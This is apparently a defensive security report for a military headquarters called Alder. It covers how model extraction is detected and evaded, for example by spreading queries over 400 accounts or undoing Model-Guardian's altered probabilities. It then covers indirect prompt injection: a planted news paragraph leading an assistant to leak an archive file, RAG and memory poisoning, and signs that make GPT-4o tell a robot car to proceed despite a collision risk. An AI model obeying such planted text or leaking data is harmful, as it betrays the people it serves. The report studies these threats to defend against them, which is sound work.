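The distances between the images an ordinary user submits tend to follow a bell curve. Many attackers create new images by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produces a spike of nearly identical distances. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a detection threshold (δ) of 0.96 caught two such attacks, one after 120 queries and the other after 130, with no false alarms.

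Attacks were harder to detect with road signs, and one escaped at a δ of 0.87. Raising δ to 0.94 caught it after 440 queries but caused many false alarms when an honest client sent a series of photographs of one sign, taken from an approaching car. Alder's analysts may well send successive frames of the same vehicle, which could set off false alarms in the same way.

PRADA also misses attackers who don't make their queries by altering earlier images. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to attacks that use ordinary photographs or generated images. In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested PRADA against seven attacks that used generated images. In batches of 500 queries, it flagged 13% to 32% of the attack batches and 34% of the harmless ones.

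### One attacker with 400 accounts

Schwarzer and colleagues built CerberusAI, an open-source framework for testing extraction attacks, and presented their results with PRADA at a military communications conference in May 2026. PRADA measures distances between images, not the intervals between a client's successive requests as their paper says, so an attacker can't evade it by slowing down. Using many accounts does help the attacker, because each may then send too few queries for the test to start.

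The target was a small network that read MNIST digits with 98.4% accuracy, and the attacker had 2,500 queries. PRADA used a δ of 0.90 and needed at least 50 queries from a client, half the original minimum. When the attacker had 400 clients, the clients took turns sending queries. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Scenario | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
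| One client, PRADA checks each client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, PRADA checks each client | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, PRADA pools all queries | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 clients with 99% harmless traffic, PRADA pools all queries | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

These scores appear to count individual queries. If so, the first F1 score understates PRADA's value, because a single alarm could be enough to suspend the account. In the second scenario, each client sent about six queries, so the test never started. An opponent with 40 of Alder's accounts would have to send about 62 queries from each, which is enough to start this version of the test but not the original one.

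In the last scenario, PRADA could not distinguish attacks from harmless queries. Attacks made up 1% of the traffic, so a detector that flagged every query would have 1% precision and 100% recall, almost exactly PRADA's scores.

The attack may still have been noticed. Schwarzer and colleagues meant the harmless traffic to make the whole stream look normal, but with a recall of 99.3%, the alarm must have been on almost all the time. Pooled PRADA has a single alarm for the whole stream, so it may have detected the attack correctly without showing which queries belonged to it. The paper reports no run with the same traffic and no attack, so the harmless traffic alone might also have set off the alarm.

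The cover traffic also makes each attacking client easier to test individually. At a steady 99% cover, 2,500 attack queries need about 250,000 queries in total, or 625 for each of the 400 clients. That is far above the minimum of 50, so a defender could also run PRADA on every client. Schwarzer and colleagues don't report such a test. It might find nothing, since only about six of each client's 625 queries would be attacks, but the experiment doesn't show that one attacker can escape both versions of PRADA at once.

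An attacker might need far fewer dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA on MNIST takes roughly three to nine dummy queries for each useful one. For this attack, that would mean 25 to 62 queries per client, below the original minimum of 100. However, they calculated only the distances the dummy images would need, and the strategies they tried for making such images failed.

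### Verified identities and query budgets

A query budget limits what an opponent can learn even if no detector recognises the attack. Alder could issue each analyst a smart card so that one person can't open several accounts. It could also set a budget for each mission instead of a daily limit.

How much this helps depends on the attack. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, data-free attacks, which use generated images, were allowed 10 or 20 million queries. At Alder's present limit of 500 images per account per day, an opponent with 40 accounts would need 1,000 days to send 20 million. But in *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made good copies of a photograph classifier with 50,000 queries, which the same opponent could send in two and a half days. At a limit of 600 images per account per month, sending 50,000 would take just over two months.

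Honest analysts would lose no accuracy, but they could run out of queries during an offensive, so an officer would need to be able to raise the budget quickly. An adaptive attacker would respond by stealing more accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest spotting linked accounts by their network addresses, but partner accounts taken over in six countries would have genuine, unrelated addresses.

### Labels only, and altered answers

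Another approach is to make each answer less useful. Chen and colleagues compared several ways to do this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran 12 attacks, including some that try to reconstruct the original answers from altered ones. The table gives the best result any attack achieved.

| What the model returns | Accuracy for honest users | Best copy's accuracy | Best copy's agreement with the original |
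|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 92.74% | 87.42% | 88.24% |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal place | 92.74% | 87.45% | 88.67% |
| Label only | 92.74% | 85.24% | 87.13% |
| Altered by ModelGuard, an earlier method | 92.74% | 85.16% | 86.78% |
| Altered by QUEEN | 90.01% | 84.24% | 86.54% |

Rounding had no useful effect. Returning only the label lowered the best copy's accuracy by about two points, almost as much as ModelGuard did, and is much simpler.

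Returning only labels, without probabilities, may protect against evasion more than the table suggests. Juuti and colleagues made copies of a digit classifier from 50 images per class and used them to design altered images. Of these images, 65% fooled the original when the attacker had seen probabilities and 48% when the attacker had seen only labels. The difference was much smaller for road signs, where over 90% of the images fooled the classifier either way. Withholding probabilities also prevents analysts from seeing how confident the classifier is.

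QUEEN tries to mistrain an attacker's copy of the model. It tracks how much of each class a client's queries have covered, and when the coverage passes a threshold, it starts returning false probabilities. It chooses them using models that imitate a half-trained copy. Suppose the true probability of "tank" is 0.9 and the imitation models give 0.7. Returning the true probability would pull the copy's estimate up towards 0.9. QUEEN instead returns 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5, which pulls the estimate down by the same amount.

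When an attacker trained directly on these answers, the copy did no better than guessing. The best adaptive attack, which estimates the original probabilities from the altered ones, still produced a copy with 84.24% accuracy. QUEEN reduced the accuracy of this attacker's copy by about 3.2 points and the accuracy of the answers honest users received by 2.7. The copy's agreement with the original model, which matters more for rehearsing evasion, fell by only 1.7 points.

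Yang and colleagues designed Model-Guardian to spare honest users. A detector checks query images for the traces that image generators leave. If it flags an image, the system adds the same number r to every class probability and rescales them to add up to 1. The order of the classes stays the same, so the top label does not change. With ten classes and an r of 0.5, a probability of 0.91 becomes (0.91 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.235. The system also cuts off any client that has sent 50,000 queries if more than half were flagged.

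On CIFAR-10, the full system reduced the accuracy of the best copy from 94% to 15% and left accuracy for honest users unchanged. Altering the probabilities without the detector or the cut-off reduced the best copy's accuracy only to 62%. Yang and colleagues concede that their method can't resist colluding accounts. The attacks had 20 million queries, so slightly more than 400 accounts could send them all without any account reaching 50,000.

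An attacker can also undo the alteration. With ten classes, the original probability is the altered one multiplied by (1 + 10r), minus r, so when r is 0.5, 0.235 × 6 − 0.5 gives back 0.91. The attacker can estimate r from the smallest probabilities in the altered answers, which never fall below r / (1 + 10r). None of the seven attacks that Yang and colleagues tested was designed to undo the alteration. An attacker could also ignore the probabilities and keep only the top label. *D-ADD* points out that this makes any alteration that preserves the label almost useless.

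### Detection across accounts

*FDINet* (Yao et al., 2023) searches for accounts that are working together. It measures how far each query's internal features deviate from those of the model's normal inputs, and a second classifier searches for clients with similar deviations. Yao and colleagues report that FDINet withstood an attack they designed to evade it, but a defender's own attack is usually weaker than one by an outsider who wants the defence to fail.

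*FlowGuard* (2026) describes a defence for intrusion detectors in energy systems. It estimates how likely each query would be in normal traffic and rejects the unlikely ones. The score does not depend on which account sent the query, so spreading an attack over 100 clients does not help the attacker. The evaluation uses data-free attacks, whose artificial queries should stand out. An intelligence service that sends real aerial photographs would be much harder to catch this way.

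Attackers can also hide attack queries among harmless ones or increase their activity slowly, so that the detector comes to treat it as normal. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines both methods and notes that honest clients sometimes behave as if they were coordinated. At Alder, analysts from six nations may all send photographs of one convoy on the same morning, and automatic blocking would cut them off when they most need the classifier. Monitoring across accounts also requires partners to let Alder pool their query records, which some may refuse.

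### Watermarks

A watermark is a set of unusual inputs that the owner trains the model to answer in a chosen way. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. Watermarks can have very little effect on honest users. An abstract on the research portal CPS-VO reports that WAFFLE, a watermark for models that several parties train together, lowered test accuracy by 0.17% and added 3.2% to the computation.

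Chen and colleagues point out that a watermark can only prove a theft after it has happened, and that it doesn't help if the thief keeps the copy private. An opponent who wants to rehearse attacks has no reason to show the copy to anyone. Alder could use a watermark to identify a model found on captured enemy equipment, though the opponent may have removed the mark through further training.

### Protecting the weights on captured equipment

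Encryption protects the detector on a captured drone only if the captor doesn't also get the key. Alder could load the key into the drone's temporary memory before each flight, so that it disappears when the power fails. But a drone that lands intact with a charged battery would still have the key.

The drone could erase the key when it loses its radio link, but an opponent could then disable the detector by jamming the link. A timer that erases the key soon after the planned landing is safer, although the drone would lose its detector if the flight ran late. These measures do not change the detector's accuracy, but they make it less reliable.

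Some processors can isolate a model from the other software on the device. This makes the model's file harder to copy, but Juuti and colleagues cite an attack that used a hardware side channel to infer the structure of a model isolated by Intel's SGX. Isolation also doesn't stop someone who captures a working drone from querying its model by holding pictures in front of the camera.

### Measures for Alder's classifier

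Alder's opponent has 40 accounts, six months and probably an archive of real aerial photographs. PRADA and detectors of generated images would miss much of what this opponent sends, and QUEEN would reduce accuracy for honest analysts nearly as much as for an adaptive attacker. Alder should therefore start with measures that don't depend on recognising the attack.

The classifier should accept only images that match an entry in a partner's flight records, which stops the opponent from choosing queries freely. An officer can approve exceptions, such as a photograph from the web. With the monthly budget of 600 images per account, the 40 accounts could send 144,000 images in six months, compared with 3.6 million under the present limit. Since 144,000 is still almost three times the number Chen and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, the budget delays a copy but probably won't prevent one.

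Partner accounts should receive only labels. Analysts still need to know when the classifier is unsure, but a warning on doubtful images would show the opponent which ones are close to a decision boundary. A small team at the headquarters could see the confidence scores and check the doubtful images before anyone acts on them. This takes staff time and delays some answers.

Alder should also monitor queries per account and across all accounts, and have a person investigate each alarm before blocking anyone. A watermark is worth adding if its overhead is as low as WAFFLE's, but it should be the last defence added.

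Alder's testers should then repeat their copying test under these limits, using 40 accounts and 144,000 real photographs. They should know every defence in use and run the test with and without cover traffic. If attacks designed on the copy still fool the drone's detector, the designers should train the detector from a different base model and test again.

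## How text planted in content takes over an agent, and how to measure the risk

Alder's intelligence assistant runs on a commercial language model, so an opponent who wants to control the assistant can practise on the same model family for the price of a subscription, without copying a model first. To reach the real assistant, the opponent only has to write something that it will read.

### One sequence of tokens

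A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Alder's software joins the standing instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence, and the model predicts what should come next. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Developers train models to give more weight to instructions in some parts than in others, which makes that behaviour likely but does not guarantee it.

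Older software can enforce the separation between commands and data. A website looking up a customer can send the database the command and the customer's name separately, and the database will treat the name as data whatever it contains. Mostafavi (2026) makes this comparison in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* and points out that an agent uses natural language for its data, control logic and communication with other programs.

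Markers that show a page's structure still help models resist planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, gave 13 models web pages that contained such instructions. Some smaller models obeyed in up to 8% of trials when software had reduced the pages to plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page structure.

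An assistant can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because some documents, such as military operations orders, consist of instructions. A civilian example is the README file, which tells developers how to install a program. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions to leak private data in README files from real projects. A commercial agent sent the data out in up to 85% of trials, and none of the 15 people in a user study noticed the planted text.

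### One planted document at Alder

Suppose an opponent runs a small news site near the border, and Alder's assistant reads it every day. The attack could take five steps.

1. **Retrieval.** An analyst asks which units are near a certain bridge. The software searches the archive and selects the five passages closest to the question, one of them from the opponent's site.
2. **Reading.** The software pastes the passages into the prompt. Most of the opponent's passage is accurate reporting about the bridge. One paragraph, in the style of a routine handling note, asks for an extra search on another subject and for someone outside to receive the result.
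3. **Changed plan.** The model was about to draft an answer. It now treats the extra search as part of the task.
4. **Tool calls.** The model requests the search and then a message. The software checks whether the assistant may search the archive and send messages. It may, so both requests go through.
5. **Effect.** An archive file leaves the headquarters, and the analyst receives a sensible summary about the bridge.

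The assistant has become a confused deputy, and every permission check passes.

In another version, the attacker plants an instruction in the document to leave one brigade out of the assistant's summary, and the commander receives a report that omits it. This needs no tool call after the assistant reads the document, so a log of tool calls would look normal.

### Getting the document retrieved

Alder's archive grows by about 7.3 million documents a year, and a planted document has no effect until the software retrieves it. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. They turn the question into a list too, then score how close each passage is to it. If every list is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, a common way to score a passage is to multiply the numbers in the same positions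 of the two lists and add the results.

Suppose the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). An honest report with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. A planted passage with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it ranks higher. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues planted texts in a database used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. Each text had one part that resembled the expected question, to get the text retrieved, and another that led the model to a false answer. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The size of the database offered little protection because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question.

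Zou and colleagues chose the questions in advance. An opponent of Alder can't do that directly, but can provoke a question by moving a brigade to the bridge. The attack also planted false facts instead of commands, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often a model would obey a planted instruction, though it suggests that getting a text retrieved may be easier than getting the model to obey it.

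### Other routes into the prompt

Public web pages are the easiest place to plant text, but an opponent could also let Alder capture a laptop or a folder of orders, expecting the assistant to translate and summarise them. Armies have long left misleading papers for enemy officers to find and believe, but text planted for an assistant only has to reach the model. A stolen partner account would let the opponent send messages that appear to come from an ally.

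Attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's tools. Many agents connect to their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The model reads each tool's description and its results, and either can carry planted instructions. Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. So did 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common the problem is among all servers and skills.

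If the agent has a memory, planted text can outlast the conversation. The Brazilian Air Force assistant stored a reviewer's complaint as a rule and changed its later answers, and it could store an opponent's sentence the same way. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns that an assistant may recall a planted instruction weeks later, in an unrelated conversation. He adds that researchers have demonstrated the technique but attackers don't yet use it widely. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate research teams demonstrated four attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including memory poisoning.

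Planted instructions can also spread from one agent to another. An agent that obeys an instruction may copy it into a report, which the next agent receives from a source inside the headquarters. A filter that checks only outside documents would miss the copied instruction.

### Signs that give orders to a drone

A vision-language model processes images and text together and can read words that appear in a scene. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues designed signs that exploit this ability. Their software searched for wordings and colours that worked across a set of images, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. They then tested the signs on new images.

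In the three tasks, a drone had to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing, a car had to respond correctly at a crossing, and a second drone had to find a particular police car. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 71%, 82% and 91% of the new images respectively when they contained a sign, and in at most 2% when they did not.

They also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car that should have stopped for a vehicle ahead. GPT-4o output an instruction to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93% when it stood nearby, compared with 4% without a sign. One of its explanations included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 54% and 42%, but its rate without a sign was also higher, at 17%.

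A sign's wording mattered more than its design. In the landing task, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and improving the colours raised this to about 73%. With a poorly chosen phrase, the best colours achieved only 6%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby may not understand the instructions meant for the drone.

These experiments favour the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the model's instructions and could test signs on it beforehand, and GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which studies teams of robots, favours the attacker even more by inserting the text directly into the model's input. Its success rates are an upper bound because a real camera would misread some signs. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several related attacks on navigation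 and robot control that researchers tested in simulation or staged scenes.

The detector on Alder's drone recognises vehicles but can't read text, so a written order would not affect it, though a visual pattern without an instruction still might. Written orders become a risk if Alder lets its assistant examine the frames the drone sends home, because words painted on a roof will then enter the assistant's prompt with the picture.

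### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Planted instructions now appear on the open web, though most are crude.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had planted about 80% of them. Many were meant to identify bots or keep them from using the site's content, and others to improve someone's reputation. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,300 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

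Google searched the same public web archive and found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious ones were mostly simple and seemed unlikely to work, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Criminals have since begun developing tools for the attack, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

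Both web searches looked for known phrases, so they would miss an instruction that an intelligence service had disguised as an ordinary paragraph. The counts are therefore a minimum and provide little evidence about capable attackers.

No confirmed prompt injection attack on a military agent appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because armed forces seldom publish such incidents. An assistant that leaves out a brigade because of planted text also looks much like one that leaves it out by mistake.

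### Current success rates

Much of the research uses AgentDojo, a test bed that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent 97 everyday tasks, such as answering email or paying a bill, in simulated applications, and plants instructions in the data that the tools return. It records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker reached their goal. Both scores matter because an agent that refused every task would resist every attack but be useless.

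Developers also publish success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. The table uses figures quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for the last three models.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
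|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | not quoted | 20.0% within 15 |

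Only the last three rows come from the same test. They show a large gap between leading models in July 2026, so the choice of model matters.

The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded through the graphical interface. Safeguards around the model can matter as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An organisation that builds its own assistant on the same model may not get those safeguards, so it should not assume the lower figure applies.

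No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is an improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of them, at 95% confidence. An opponent will also look for scenarios outside the sample.

Developers' figures are hard to compare because each company decides what to test. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only one type of connection and used attacks that were already known.

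### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against planted instructions and others against users who try to get harmful answers. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

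On AgentDojo, the ready-made attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against two defences that rely on prompt wording, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that relies on additional training, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that look for planted instructions failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

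The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including large computing budgets and, in attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An opponent can't see those scores inside Alder, but if Alder uses a commercial filter, the opponent can buy the same one and practise on it. The study shows that a defence's result against a fixed list of attacks is almost no guide to how it will perform against an opponent who adapts. It covered only 12 defences and tested each by itself, so it doesn't show that every possible defence will fail.

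### How exposure adds up

Suppose the opponent plants the 1,000 documents in Alder's threat table and the assistant reads half of them. Suppose also that each has a 0.5% chance of success, the same as one attempt against Opus 4.8. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

- 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.082 ≈ 92%

The 500 hostile documents would be only one in 7,300 of those the assistant reads in six months. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63%, far above the 5% that Alder accepts.

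The attempts may well not be independent, because the documents all target the same model and may use the same trick. Suppose the opponent has one trick, and there is a 10% chance that Alder's assistant is vulnerable to it. If it is vulnerable, each document has a 5% chance of working, and otherwise none works. The average rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 documents works is only about 10%.

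The published figures for Opus 4.5 show the same effect. If attempts had been independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have given a 99% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, probably because some targets resisted every attempt.

For a given average rate, differences of this kind can only lower the chance of at least one success, but they also make successes cluster. If the trick suits the assistant, about 25 of the 500 documents will work, perhaps in the same week. An opponent who practises on a commercial copy can also raise the average rate by planting only the tricks that worked there. Alder should therefore treat 92% as an estimate for an opponent who doesn't learn, since a patient one could do better.

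### Measuring the risk at Alder

Testers should plant documents in a copy of the archive and let the retrieval software find them, because pasting the text straight into the prompt skips retrieval, the first step of the attack. They should then count how many documents reach each stage. Suppose they plant 1,000 documents, the assistant reads 500, ten change its plan and four cause harm. The success rate is 0.4% of the documents planted, 0.8% of those read and 40% of those that changed the plan. A success rate is therefore of little use unless testers state its denominator.

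Each route by which planted text can reach an agent needs its own test, since a model that resists planted text in web pages may follow the same text in a tool's output or a photograph. Testers also need to run the same task without the planted document for comparison, because a language model may leave a brigade out of its output for no apparent reason.

The attackers in the test must adapt. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers that keep revising their text until it works, including one that sees only the model's written answers. Alder should use similar programs along with skilled people, because people did much better in the competition. According to the threat table, the opponent doesn't know the assistant's standing instructions. But instructions leak, so testers should also run the attacks with attackers who know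 them.

The number of successful attacks can mislead too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) explains that an automated tool may find thousands that are all rewordings of one trick. Testers should therefore also count the different techniques, and they should check the successes by hand because Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges are unreliable and open to manipulation.

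For each route, the report should state the attack's success rate after one attempt and after the opponent has used its full budget, and the share of ordinary tasks the assistant still completes. Alder will have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or connects a new source. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

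## Designing an agent that planted text cannot command

Alder's designers can reduce how often the intelligence assistant obeys planted text and how much harm it can do when it obeys. Filters and training make each planted document less likely to succeed, but an opponent who plants hundreds needs only one to work. Limiting the harm requires changes to the software around the model, so that the assistant can't send an archive file outside even when it obeys planted text.

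### What filters cost

A filter is usually a small separate model that reads each document first and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters, PromptGuard and PIGuard, on AgentDojo. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the attacks were fixed texts in five styles. The table also includes a simpler defence, which repeats the user's request after each document.

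| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks finished under attack | User's tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the request | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

The filters did no visible harm to useful work until an attack began. Once it did, they discarded each flagged document whole, including the facts the agent needed. An opponent who can add a comment to a legitimate web page about the bridge could deliberately make the filter discard the page. Alder's filter should therefore hold flagged documents for a person to read and alert the analyst that something is missing.

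PromptGuard also has a large weakness that its average doesn't show. It stopped nearly every attack in three of the styles, but 31% of the attacks that imitated the format of the agent's tools succeeded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend filters in their May 2026 guidance, but say that input controls only partially mitigate the risks.

### Training a model to resist

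Developers can also train the model itself to ignore planted text. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives a recipe that needs no hand-written answers:

1. Take a request and its document from a training set, and a second request from elsewhere in the set.
2. Plant the second request at a random position in the document.
3. Have the original model answer each request separately. Its answer to the first is the preferred response, and its answer to the second is the rejected one.
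4. Train the model to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The random position should keep the model from learning shortcuts, such as ignoring the end of every document. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs. When He and colleagues tested the method on Llama-8B, a small open model, ready-made attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time against the trained model, compared with 13.5% for the original. But the trained model finished only 29.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original.

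Many developers instead run an automated attacker against the model, collect the attacks that work and train on those. He and colleagues tested whether training on a larger collection makes a better defence. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

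He and his colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection. They attacked both copies on 40 new tasks, using three methods that were not used in training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

He and colleagues suspect that the two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept reusing a few techniques. Both programs earn a reward for variety, but they measure variety by wording, so they can earn the reward by rephrasing. To check, He and colleagues had a language model sort the successful attacks by technique and score, from 0 to 1, how well each collection accounted for attacks from outside it. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. This helps explain why thousands of extra attacks added little protection, but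 not why the larger collection gave a worse result. Nobody has checked the scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

The difference may also be partly chance. With 40 tasks per copy, the 95% margin around the 20-point gap is about 21 points if the results are independent, so the true gap could be zero. Both copies faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the margin. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, but in two of those three the gap was only one or two tasks. The experiment shows that a count of successful attacks is a poor measure of a defence, but it is much weaker evidence that extra attacks do harm.

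He and colleagues' own system, also called PIPETTE, gives its attack program an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks from Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. The same reinforcement learning on this collection reduced the worst result to 8 of 40, so the collection's size did no harm when the attacks were varied.

PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest document tries to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. The training then scores individual words. Suppose the model would choose a word with probability 0.6 when told to ignore the planted text, and 0.2 when told to obey it. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 1.1, is positive, so training reinforces the word. This feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole task, which can teach the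 agent to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. The trained Qwen3-4B finished 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, three more than the original model.

The harder test lets an attacker rewrite the planted text up to 248 times per task, using the agent's responses to guide the changes. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
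|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the ready-made attacks, but when the attacker rewrote them, the defence prevented only two of the seven hijackings on Llama-8B. PIPETTE did much better, but the attacker ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, and a state could use a far stronger one. Earlier defences also seemed effective until other teams attacked them.

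Alder's assistant runs on a commercial model that its designers probably can't retrain in this way. As Help Net Security suggests, they can ask the vendor how many distinct attack techniques its testing covered, how well the agent resisted attack over hundreds of attempts, and how much ordinary work it still finished.

### Removing powers the assistant doesn't need

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task requires. Alder's assistant can currently use all its tools, whatever the analyst has asked for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

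Alder can partly close this gap by running every search with the permissions of the analyst who asked, which stops a partner analyst from using the assistant as a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. They also recommend separate roles, such as a Reader and an Actuator, and say that no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

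Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test for dangerous combinations. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. Alder's assistant has all three, since it reads public web pages, searches a secret archive and sends messages. Removing any one of the three prevents the archive file theft described earlier.

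The assistant can also change its combination partway through a session. It could start by browsing the web without access to the archive, then lose its outside connection before the archive opens. Text planted on a web page would still be in the prompt, but it could no longer make the assistant send anything out. The switch has to be one-way. Alder should also count writing to long-term memory as a change, because a sentence stored in a closed session could resurface in one with an outside connection.

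The rule is easy to apply, but it treats all permitted messages alike. An assistant that must read the web, use the archive and send reports therefore needs either constant supervision or a more precise control. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Keeping documents away from the planner

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that a model may obey anything it reads. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the software must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

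In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a named superior, it plans to read the calendar and write one email to that superior's address. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add another action or change the address, but it can still change what the email says.

The two-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, separates the work further. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can have the software put VAR1 into a message, but never receives the contents of VAR1 itself.

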